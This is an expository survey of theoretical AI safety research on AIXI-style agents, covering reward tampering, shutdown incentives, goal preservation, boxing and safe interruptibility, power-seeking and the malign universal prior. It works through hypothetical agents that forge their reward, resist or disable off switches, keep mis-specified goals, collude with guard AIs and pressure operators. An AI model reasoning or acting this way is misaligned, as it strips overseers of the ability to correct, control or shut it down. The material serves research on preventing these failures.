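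Real learners may also lack the stability that the theorems assume. Kim and Lee point out that the theory sets aside catastrophic forgetting, in which a system loses old knowledge as it learns new things, by assuming a perfect Bayesian learner. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) argue that an agent much smaller than its world may do best by adapting continually instead of settling on a fixed solution. AIXI never drops a hypothesis that fits its data, however unlikely, so it can return to it later. If nothing has gone wrong for a long time, an agent with limited memory may discard the hypothesis that a certain action is dangerous, and then have to rediscover the danger by taking the action.

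## Would a universal agent interfere with its own reward?

Even with unlimited memory and computing time, AIXI can defeat its designers' purpose, because it maximises the reward it receives, however that reward comes about. If the cleaning robot from the earlier example can reach its operator's reward button, it can press the button itself and leave the floor dirty.

Reward tampering, called wireheading in older papers, means gaining reward by changing how it is produced or delivered. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a real example from 1954, when James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. According to the reference page *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users couldn't rely on that channel to train it.

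### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied the problem by placing a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world in the usual way and one that is a program for the box. The box runs this program on every observation before the agent receives it. The initial program passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider a box likely.

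They compare four agents that plan in the same way as AIXI but maximise different things.

| Agent | What it maximises | How it uses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward it receives | Sets the reward to 1 in every round |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
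| Knowledge-seeking | The range of possible environments it can rule out | Avoids using it consistently |

Let $p$ be the probability that the reward-seeking agent gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per round. Not using it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, even if honest work would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

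$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work needs to be two-thirds sure there is a box, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence, because the value of success halves with each round of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten rounds without the box and the box can produce the right observation in one, the agent uses the box once it thinks the probability that one exists is above 1 in 512. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because it can predict an endless row of zeros without the errors that a complicated world causes.

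The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents blind themselves because they have to replace what they see. The reward-seeking agent changes only its reward and still observes everything else, which makes it more dangerous because it can notice and respond to anyone who tries to disconnect the box. Ring and Orseau argue that, if the world can also alter the agent's code, such an agent may act as if its only aim were to survive.

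### Agents that seek knowledge

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to minimise the total weight of the environments that will still fit its history at some distant time. Suppose that eight equally likely environments remain, each with a box. If the agent uses the box to replace its observations with zeros, it sees the same thing in all eight environments and rules out none. If it observes the world instead, it may be able to rule out seven.

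Ring and Orseau's argument applies to a version of the agent that fully knows the true environment when it plans. They expect the learning version to behave similarly, but they present all their results as "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than as theorems. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence.

Orseau proves in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) that a knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for some choices of horizon, and describes it as fully autonomous because it needs no teacher. But this means nobody can use reward to give it a job. The agent resists the delusion box but still isn't safe, because it could learn a great deal from experiments that harm people, and its goal doesn't penalise that harm. Ring and Orseau note that the threat of destruction makes the agent more timid,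 but this caution protects only the agent.

### The number on the box

Ring and Orseau give their agents a device for deceiving themselves, but *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent could discover how to tamper with its reward in a much more ordinary set-up. Cohen explains the argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

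Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. This assumes away the problem of measuring what people value. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. On the box hypothesis, the reward is the number the box displays. On the camera hypothesis, it is the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit all the data, but they lead to very different plans. The agent can raise the number on the box only by improving the world. It can raise the number the camera records by writing a higher number on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera.

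Holding up the paper once also tests the two hypotheses, because the box hypothesis is false if the reward matches the number on the paper. Suppose that honest work brings a reward of 0.5 per round, that the agent loses one round's reward by running the test, and that control of the camera would bring a reward of 1 in every later round. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of $p$ and has $m$ rounds left, the test has an expected gain of $0.5p(m-1)$, which exceeds the lost 0.5 if $m > 1 + 1/p$. An agent that finds the two hypotheses equally likely should therefore run the test if it has more than three rounds left.

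The test favours the camera hypothesis, because the reward does pass through the camera. But if the agent left the paper in place, people would notice and switch the agent off. To collect the maximum reward for a very long time, it has to make sure nobody can interfere. Even then, a comet might destroy the camera. Cohen points out that if more resources can reduce the risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million, a reward maximiser has a reason to use them. People need some of those resources, including energy, to grow food. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and his co-authors conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

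### Six assumptions

The argument depends on six assumptions, and Cohen discusses exceptions to several of them.

| Assumption | Where it may fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can do well |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents that someone deliberately designs to plan differently |
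| It has no overwhelming initial preference for the box hypothesis | Chess programs, for which "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than any hypothesis about computers |
| Testing the hypotheses is cheap | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
| Some available plan would give it lasting control of its reward | Agents with few possible actions |
| It can beat less capable opponents in any game that it is possible to win | Agents that are not much more capable than people |

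The third assumption is the weakest for a universal agent, because it depends on the prior. Suppose the shortest program for the camera hypothesis is $k$ bits longer than the one for the box hypothesis. With the rewards above, the test is worthwhile only if the agent has more than $2^k + 2$ rounds left. This is about a thousand rounds for 10 bits and about a trillion for 40 bits, or 35,000 years at one round per second. A strong enough prior bias towards the box hypothesis would therefore keep the agent from running the test.

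But maintaining such a bias would be difficult. If a smudge on the lens ever makes a 3 look like an 8, and the reward follows the camera, the agent learns the result of the test without having to run it. The box hypothesis then fits the data only if its program includes an exception for that round, which makes the program longer. Cohen also argues that an agent whose work requires it to understand computers and cameras in detail can represent the camera hypothesis with little added complexity.

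One of Cohen's interviewers suggests holding the paper up to the camera during training and telling the agent that the resulting reward doesn't count. But the agent has to receive that message somehow, perhaps through another button. The data then fit a slightly longer hypothesis, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses that button. Cohen accepts that many such additions might make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like to see research on this.

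Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) argue in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* that AIXI will probably come to believe that its reward depends on which key someone presses, because this is true. The argument isn't a proof, because AIXI is guaranteed to learn only the consequences of actions it actually takes, and it may stop exploring before it tests this hypothesis. For example, if AIXI had a dogmatic prior that touching the camera ends all reward, it would never touch the camera. AIXI would therefore plausibly tamper with its reward under a reasonable prior, but not under every universal prior.

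The fifth assumption also needs support from outside the theory. If a failed attempt ends all reward and honest work yields 0.9 of the maximum, tampering has the higher expected reward only if its chance of success is above 90%. An agent may then do honest work until its chances improve. Cohen expects agents that can't take control to avoid tampering, since people would shut them down. If he is right, we can infer little about what a stronger agent would do from a weaker one's good behaviour.

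The interviewers suggest using other AI systems as guards. Cohen replies that guards of the same kind would also tamper with their reward if they could. A very advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them if they don't interfere, and they would have no reason to refuse. Cohen assumes here that the guards care about distant rewards and believe the offer. Guards with very short horizons might refuse it, but they might also be worse at guarding.

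### Is reward a goal or a training signal?

Some researchers object that the argument rests on a misunderstanding of reward. In the post *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that reward shapes an agent's behaviour during training without necessarily becoming what the agent pursues. One of the interviewers compares training to dog breeding. A breeder who keeps choosing the dog in each litter that performs best at a task would produce dogs that are good at it, but the dogs might never learn that they were being selected, and wouldn't necessarily care about it.

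Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to work out its goal as it goes along. For example, an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with only 50 attempts at each, has to watch the score, guess what raises it and test those guesses to do well. It therefore treats some of its observations as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with those observations. Cohen also doubts that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to. He thinks "it believes reward comes from winning" and "it just wants to win" describe the same behaviour in a chess program.

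The video-game example shows that a capable agent needs to learn from the score, but it does not show that the agent would value a score it had forged. A person can use the score to learn the rules of a game and still have no interest in cheating. This objection does not apply to AIXI, which by definition maximises the reward it receives. It applies only when the argument is extended to trained systems, because the goal a network ends up with is an empirical question.

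The 2022 paper extends the argument to assistance games, in which the agent is unsure what a person wants and tries to infer it from what the person does. The agent may still have an incentive to tamper, because the evidence reaches it through a keyboard or a camera. If it treats the person's instructions as evidence about fixed preferences, forging them would not help it satisfy those preferences. But if it thinks its goal might be whatever its records of the person's behaviour indicate, it may try to produce records of a goal that is easy to achieve.

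Critics can reply that this relies on a crude picture of human feedback, in which the records are the agent's only evidence. People give feedback based on what they believe, and an agent can take those beliefs into account. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) develops models of a person's beliefs to help infer from such feedback what the person wants. For example, if an operator praises a robot that has swept the dirt under a rug, an agent that knows the operator can't see under the rug could infer that the operator wants a clean floor and wrongly believes it is clean.

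A better model of feedback would make forged or mistaken approval less useful to the agent. But this would help only if the agent gave most of its weight to hypotheses in which the person's preferences exist independently of the records, so the dispute again depends on the third assumption.

### Rewards that may be wrong

An agent can also receive wrong rewards without planning to. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum. The reward it observes there is high, but the true reward, which reflects what its designers want, is not. If the robot can learn about the shower only from the rewards it observes there, it can't tell whether the sensor is faulty or the true reward is high. Everitt and colleagues prove that without further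 assumptions, no agent can be sure of doing well in such problems.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" suggests letting the agent learn about the reward in one situation from feedback it receives in others. Suppose five independent sources report on the value of standing in the shower, and at most two of them are corrupt. At least three will then give the true value, so the agent can go with the majority. The method works only if the number of corrupt sources is limited, and an agent that can tamper with three of the five defeats it.

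Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, try to remove the incentive to tamper instead. They consider an agent whose reward comes from an implemented reward function, a program that converts information about the state of the world into a number. The agent may be able to rewrite this program. If people train the program from their feedback, the agent may also be able to influence that feedback so that the next update makes the program give maximum reward for everything.

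Current-RF optimisation is the principle of judging every plan by the reward function in place now, even if the plan would change that function. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds left and earns an average reward of 0.8 per round by cleaning a floor. If it spends one round rewriting its reward function to always return 1, it will receive a total of 99, compared with 80 for cleaning. A standard reward maximiser therefore rewrites the function. Under the current function, the same plan scores 0 because the floor stays dirty. A robot that follows the principle therefore keeps cleaning.

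The principle doesn't protect the reward function's inputs. If the function gives 1 whenever the camera image shows a clean floor, the current function also gives 1 when a photograph of a clean floor is placed in front of the lens. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats this as a separate problem and argues that a combination of design principles can remove the incentive to tamper with either the function or its inputs.

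One approach is to have the agent value the state of the world according to its model, instead of valuing what it sees. An agent that has covered its lens with a photograph of a clean floor still knows that the real floor is dirty. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model, but argues that inaccurate models cause simpler failures anyway, as when someone mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots themselves while trying to dry their hair.

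The reply is fair, but an accurate model isn't enough, because the designers also have to find the part of it that represents the floor. AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict percepts, and Cohen and colleagues note that such a model need not represent the world's state in a form we would recognise. Both principles therefore need something that AIXI lacks, either a reward function that it can inspect or a model that people can interpret.

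### BoMAI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which maximises the reward it receives in a setting where power over the outside world shouldn't help. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They interact in episodes of limited length, and BoMAI maximises only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rounds get a reward of 0.

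If BoMAI persuades the operator to leave the room and build a machine that will seize control of the computer, BoMAI will have received all the rewards it tries to maximise before the machine is finished. The room is needed as well as the short horizon, because a robot that plans only two rounds ahead will still press its own reward button if it can reach it. The room prevents anything outside from affecting the reward before the horizon ends.

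BoMAI leaves exploration to a mentor, a second person who chooses its actions for whole episodes at a time. The more BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its prior leaves it only a finite amount to learn, so Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of the handover probabilities have a finite expected sum. For example, the probability of handing over episode $i$ might fall as $i^{-0.6}$, in which case the mentor would control about 600 of the first million episodes. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would. Both results assume that BoMAI's prior gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy. The prior has to cover many possibilities to include them, which makes the algorithm far too slow to be practical.

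The safety result is harder to prove, because BoMAI has to learn that the outside world doesn't affect its reward. The computer stores the rewards in memory, which someone could alter later. One hypothesis is that BoMAI's reward is the number the operator enters, and another is that its reward is the number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both fit the data, just as the box and camera hypotheses did. Under the second hypothesis, BoMAI could get more reward by tricking the operator into causing the memory to change after the door opens.

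Cohen and colleagues designed a prior that works against the second hypothesis. Each program in it can use limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory only between episodes. It must print an episode's rewards before the episode ends, so if those rewards depend on what happens outside afterwards, the program has to simulate these events in the limited memory. Every extra bit of that memory multiplies the program's weight by a number $\beta$ below 1. With $\beta = 0.001$, five extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of $10^{15}$.

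The theorem also needs a "space requirements" assumption, which is that any sufficiently accurate program in which outside events could affect the reward in this way uses more of the limited memory than a perfectly accurate model of the true environment. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. For any fixed $\beta$ there may still be some chance of failure, and the theorem doesn't limit how long BoMAI could take to become safe. A smaller $\beta$ also gives the true environment a lower starting weight, so making BoMAI safer may slow its learning.

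As preliminary evidence for the assumption, Cohen and colleagues compare ten tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments. For each task, they take the smallest neural network that performed above the median. The networks' widths range from 8 units for a task with three state variables to 1,600 for one with 24. Larger environments tend to need larger networks, but the comparison doesn't test the assumption itself, which is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room. A program might also simplify its model of the room slightly and use the memory saved for a crude rule about the outside world. The assumption holds only if this is impossible once the program has to be accurate enough.

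The physical requirements are also strict. No information may leave the room while the door is closed, and Cohen and colleagues propose a design that blocks all known ways for information to escape. The computer must be disconnected from any network and must run the algorithm as written.

Even if all of this holds, BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, because an agent with no goals outside the room leaves people free to discover its mistakes and try again. In the next episode, for instance, the operators could ask for the best argument against a proposed solution. Cohen and colleagues are more concerned about blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. But BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can leave the room and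 do nothing. This defence works only if the operator recognises the manipulation. An operator who carries out a flawed plan in good faith could still do a great deal of harm, and BoMAI has no reason to prevent it.

Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about the period before BoMAI becomes unambitious. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates this, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. That order seems likely if BoMAI starts out knowing nothing, but less likely if the operator's first messages contain an encyclopedia.

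## Would it protect itself, its goals or its off switch?

An agent can collect reward only while it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist shutdown whether it earns that reward as intended or has seized control of it. But AIXI has no survival instinct, so how it treats an off switch depends on the value its equation gives to a future with no more observations or rewards.

### Death as missing probability

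Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities the mixture assigns to the possible next percepts can sum to less than one. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. An agent dies, in their sense, when it acts and the environment returns no percept. Its policy needs a new percept to choose the next action, so it never acts again.

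In a second model, death is a trap where the agent receives the same percept, with a reward of 0, for ever. Every policy provably has the same value in both models, so AIXI behaves as if death were worth exactly zero, although nobody set that value.

Suppose a robot earns 0.6 per round for cleaning, with a discount factor of 0.9. Cleaning forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and switching itself off is worth 0, so it keeps cleaning. Now subtract 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Cleaning forever is now worth −0.4/(1 − 0.9) = −4. Switching off is still worth 0, because the robot then receives no percepts and so has no rewards to subtract from. It therefore switches itself off.

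In ordinary reinforcement learning, if the interaction never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of every policy by 10 and leaves their ranking unchanged. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided that some other action has a value above zero. They also prove that if rewards are always negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available.

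The theorems cover only certain, immediate death, but the same arithmetic applies to an off switch that someone might press. Suppose the cleaning robot has a discount of 0.99 and a 1% chance in each round that its operator switches it off. Its future is worth about 30, compared with 60 without the switch. If it could disable the switch by giving up ten rounds of reward, its future would be worth about 49, even allowing for the risk of being switched off during those rounds. If its rewards were on the scale from −1 to 0, the robot would press the switch itself.

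### An agent that wants to end

Martin and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that the reward scale could serve as a "tripwire". An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to find a way, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. Unlike other tripwires, this one doesn't need someone to specify a forbidden condition, which a clever agent might get around.

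They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. If the quickest way to get switched off is to alarm its operators, the agent has a reason to alarm them. It may also have a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it.

Making shutdown the goal can also fail if an agent confuses steps towards a goal with the goal itself, a problem that *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers. Such an agent gives itself some credit for each step towards shutdown, and may stay on to keep taking them. This doesn't apply to AIXI, which calculates long-run value exactly, but it could apply to a trained system.

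*Existential Indifference* (2026) proposes a system that does not value its own survival and cannot treat its existence as a variable when it plans. It is hard to see how to build this into AIXI, because any program that predicts when rewards will stop already contains the relevant information, even if it has no recognisable concept of the agent's existence.

### Growing confidence in survival

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its world is, but it can't learn from its own death. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to a safe world and to a risky one that is identical except for a 10% chance of death in every round. The risky world is the real one. Each time the agent survives a round, the weight of the risky world relative to the safe one falls by 10%. After surviving 20 rounds, the agent gives the risky world a probability of about 11%, and so puts its chance of dying in the next round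 at about 1%, when the true chance is still 10%.

Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death goes to zero as it survives, whatever the true risk. The result holds in every computable environment, including those in which the agent watches others die. A threat to switch the agent off for misbehaviour would therefore deter it less each time it misbehaved and was not switched off.

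AIXI becomes sure that it will survive if it carries on as it is, but, as with its other predictions, this certainty need not extend to actions it never takes. If it never jumps off a cliff, it can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

### Missing probability as ignorance

All of this depends on interpreting the missing probability as the probability of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* finds no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program may stop printing because it is a poor predictor, in which case the world continues but the program doesn't predict what happens next.

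On this reading, a semimeasure stands for a whole set of probability distributions, one for each way of sharing out the missing probability among the possible futures. A cautious agent could judge each policy by the lowest expected utility in the set. The Choquet integral calculates this number. For a utility function $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u\,d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \ge b)\,db$$

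where $\nu(u \ge b)$ is the probability that the semimeasure guarantees to a utility of at least $b$.

Suppose there are two possible futures, one with utility 10 and one with utility 2. The semimeasure gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, so 0.2 is missing. The utility is certain to be at least 2 and has a probability of at least 0.5 of being 10, so the integral is 2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 6. We get the same answer by giving all the missing probability to the worse future. If the missing probability meant death, with a utility of 0, the expected utility would be 5.6. If we instead rescaled the other two probabilities to sum to one, it would be 7.

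When the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future is one in which every remaining reward is 0. The Choquet value then equals AIXI's ordinary value, so an agent that is pessimistic about the unknown acts like one that expects to die.

With other rewards, the two readings can lead to different actions. In the earlier example, the risky action gave a reward of 2 instead of 1 but had a 50% chance of ending the interaction. Always taking it had a value of 2/3, compared with 1 for the safe action. If the lowest possible reward is 1, a pessimist who reads the missing probability as ignorance expects at least 1 per round whatever happens. Always taking the risky action then has a value of 4/3, so the pessimist takes the risk.

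Shifting the rewards also no longer affects the agent's choices, because adding a constant to every utility adds the same constant to the Choquet integral and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. On the scale from −1 to 0, the cleaning robot would expect a reward of −1 in every round after the predictions ran out, for a total of −10, so it would prefer to keep cleaning, which is worth −4. Whether the robot presses its own off switch thus depends on how we interpret a technical feature of the prior. A designer could avoid the ambiguity by giving the agent an explicit percept for death and choosing the reward for that percept.

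The Choquet value has a mathematical advantage, because a program can approximate it from below under mild conditions. This isn't generally possible for the ordinary value when rewards can be negative. But Wyeth and Hutter accept that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead.

### Would it keep its goals?

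An agent that can rewrite its goals can survive and still lose them. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, since a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still pursues it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) finds that this holds for only one of three natural designs.

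In this model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use next. One example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the program earns an average of 0.6 per round if it keeps its original utility function, and the discount is 0.9. After the change, it would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 per round as measured by the original function.

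| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Makes the change |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will act as it does now | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, so may change by accident |
| Realistic | By its present goal, predicting how the change would affect its actions | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

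The hedonistic agent may end up caring only about staying switched on to enjoy its new utility function, which could make it very hard to stop. Or it may stop caring whether it survives. Everitt and colleagues leave open which will happen. AIXI most resembles the ignorant agent, because its equation assumes that it will always be able to choose the best action.

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by the original goal in the situations the agent reaches. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition and let the agent break ties in any way. Like current-RF optimisation, keeping the original goal doesn't protect the agent's inputs, so the chess program could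 still tamper with the board so that it reports a win.

A realistic agent also protects goals that its designers got wrong. Suppose a robot expects a total of 80 points from cleaning floors, and its designers want to give it a different job that would be worth 10 points by its present standard. The robot would give up as much as 70 points to stop them. An agent meant to learn its goal from people would have a reason to stop learning and keep its current goal. If its designers make it explore more than it thinks worthwhile, it may remove the exploration.

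The theorem also assumes perfect rationality. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show that self-modification can make an imperfect agent's performance deteriorate exponentially, and gradually misalign an agent that started with the right goals. They study agents that sometimes choose badly, have slightly wrong values, have an inaccurate model of the world or discount the future incorrectly. Errors might compound because an agent that makes a small mistake in designing its successor makes that successor worse at the next redesign.

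### An off switch that the agent doesn't learn to avoid

A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley generalises the contrast between the two reward scales. Thorstad (2026) explains it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* using an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. The agent prevents the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and presses the button if it prefers what it expects after a press. The theorem assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by predicting the results of each action, and doesn't mind interfering with the button as such.

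We can avoid this conclusion if the agent doesn't take the button into account when it learns what its actions are worth. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) takes this approach. Their example is a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing for the trip. A trip is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor job more important.

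Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button, an interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ replaces the agent's own policy $\pi$ with probability $\theta_t$. If $I$ is 1 when someone presses the button and 0 otherwise, the agent's actual behaviour is

$$\theta_t I\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}} + (1-\theta_t I)\,\pi$$

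The interruption probability $\theta_t$ starts below 1 and rises towards 1 over time, because an agent that people always interrupted in some situation could never learn about that situation. An agent is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions and any interruption policy, some schedule of this kind lets its own policy become asymptotically optimal. Such an agent eventually acts as if nobody will interrupt it again, so it has nothing to gain by avoiding or seeking interruptions.

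Of two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa needs a small change to become so. Q-learning values a step by the best action available afterwards, so it values going outside by the reward for carrying a box, even if the operator then intervenes. Sarsa values a step by the action that actually follows, so it includes the interruptions and learns to stay indoors. The change is to update on the action Sarsa would have chosen instead of the one the interruption forced on it. The results for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa both assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps trying every action.

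Orseau and Armstrong consider AIXI a poor candidate for safe interruptibility because it isn't asymptotically optimal even without interruptions. They instead modify Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which explores in bursts of random actions, and prove that the modified version is safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment. This holds in the weak sense that the agent's average shortfall goes to zero. They present the result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

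But Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses a button that becomes reliable very slowly. The chance that the agent ignores a press in round $t$ is $1/\log(t+1)$. With natural logarithms, this is 14% after 1,000 rounds and 7% after a million, and it falls below 1% only after about $10^{43}$ rounds. The agent makes a new random draw each round, so an operator who keeps pressing will usually succeed soon, though one ignored press could be enough for an accident. They leave open whether the button could become reliable faster.

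The modified agent also explores much more: it would start about 1,000 bursts of random actions in its first million rounds, compared with about 14 for the original. A random action might break the button, and an agent that expects no further interruptions has no reason to repair it. For the same reason, it won't prepare for a predictable interruption, such as one at 2 a.m. every night. Orseau and Armstrong say this problem may need a completely different solution. The guarantee is also asymptotic, so it is of little use for a button that people need to press only once.

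The framework assumes that the designers specified the right reward and want only to keep interruptions from distorting what the agent learns. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky describes this as one part of corrigibility, the wider problem of building an agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes. Agents that hand over control when uncertain address more of that problem.

### Does a universal agent seek power?

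The usual argument that advanced agents will seek power is that survival, resources and control are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, and that some of them, such as respect for people's preferences, may outweigh survival. The argument therefore needs assumptions about the agent's goals and how much each one counts. AIXI's definition supplies them, because AIXI maximises only reward. But whether AIXI would seek power still depends on its reward scale and its prior. A dogmatic prior, for example, could make it leave its off switch alone.

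*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* argues that universal agents would seek power even when doing so brings no extra reward. It contrasts this with *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alex Turner and colleagues, which it interprets as attributing power-seeking to the pursuit of reward. Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's choice of actions can affect what happens next. An agent with four buttons that have four distinguishable effects has 2 bits of empowerment. If every button does the same thing, or the agent is switched off, it has none.

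The argument concerns Self-AIXI, which predicts its own behaviour instead of searching through future plans. The paper adds a penalty for the gap between the agent's self-model and the optimal policy, and shows that

$$\text{variational empowerment} = \text{empowerment} - \text{gap}$$

As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and variational empowerment rises. The paper concludes that AIXI maximises empowerment, and that curiosity alone would therefore lead it to seek control.

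The equation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Closing the gap makes variational empowerment equal to the empowerment the agent has in its current situation, but doesn't move the agent to a situation where it has more. Suppose AIXI knows that one room has a single button that gives a reward of 1 per round, and another has four buttons that have different effects but each give 0.5. It will choose the first room, where its empowerment is zero. If both rooms gave the same reward, an agent that valued empowerment would choose the second, but AIXI would be indifferent. When AIXI is uncertain, it may prefer to keep its options open, but only because it expects this to lead to more reward, which is the explanation the paper was meant to go beyond.

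The added penalty is also hard to justify as part of a working agent, because calculating it requires the optimal policy that Self-AIXI is trying to learn. The paper reports no experiments and lists three idealised assumptions: the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, computation and memory are unlimited, and the agent can approximate empowerment tractably.

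## Could the universal prior favour hypotheses that mislead the agent?

AIXI's beliefs come from programs, and some of those programs may contain intelligent beings with aims of their own. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* that such programs probably carry most of the weight when someone uses the universal prior for an important decision. Researchers call a prior with this property malign. A dogmatic prior misleads an agent because of an unusual choice of universal machine, but Christiano's argument covers ordinary machines too. It has four steps:

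1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. If the laws are simple and the simulation runs for long enough, intelligent life may appear.
2. Some inhabitants work out that their universe has simple laws. They conclude that it has noticeable weight in the universal prior, and that people elsewhere may use this prior to make predictions.
3. Some of them want to influence those people's decisions. They work out what data a user of the prior is receiving and reproduce it in a place where a short program might read it. They keep the data accurate until an error would benefit them.
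4. Until then, a program that simulates their universe and reads that place predicts as well as an honest program. If the malign programs are short enough, they outweigh the honest ones when the decision comes.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) argues that a program which simulates a universe can predict correctly and then lie without any extra code for the lie, because the universe's inhabitants come up with it themselves. This answers the objection that such a program should be longer than one that only predicts correctly.

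### Counting the bits

Xu estimates the length of a malign program using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The rule takes about 4 bytes in a suitable programming language. Xu guesses that a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life would take another 8 bytes, and a rule for reading one cell at regular intervals another 2. Allowing for error, he puts the total between 10 and 1,000 bytes. Nobody has shown that such a small pattern leads to life, and the estimate leaves out any extra bytes needed to get the inhabitants to reproduce our data in particular.

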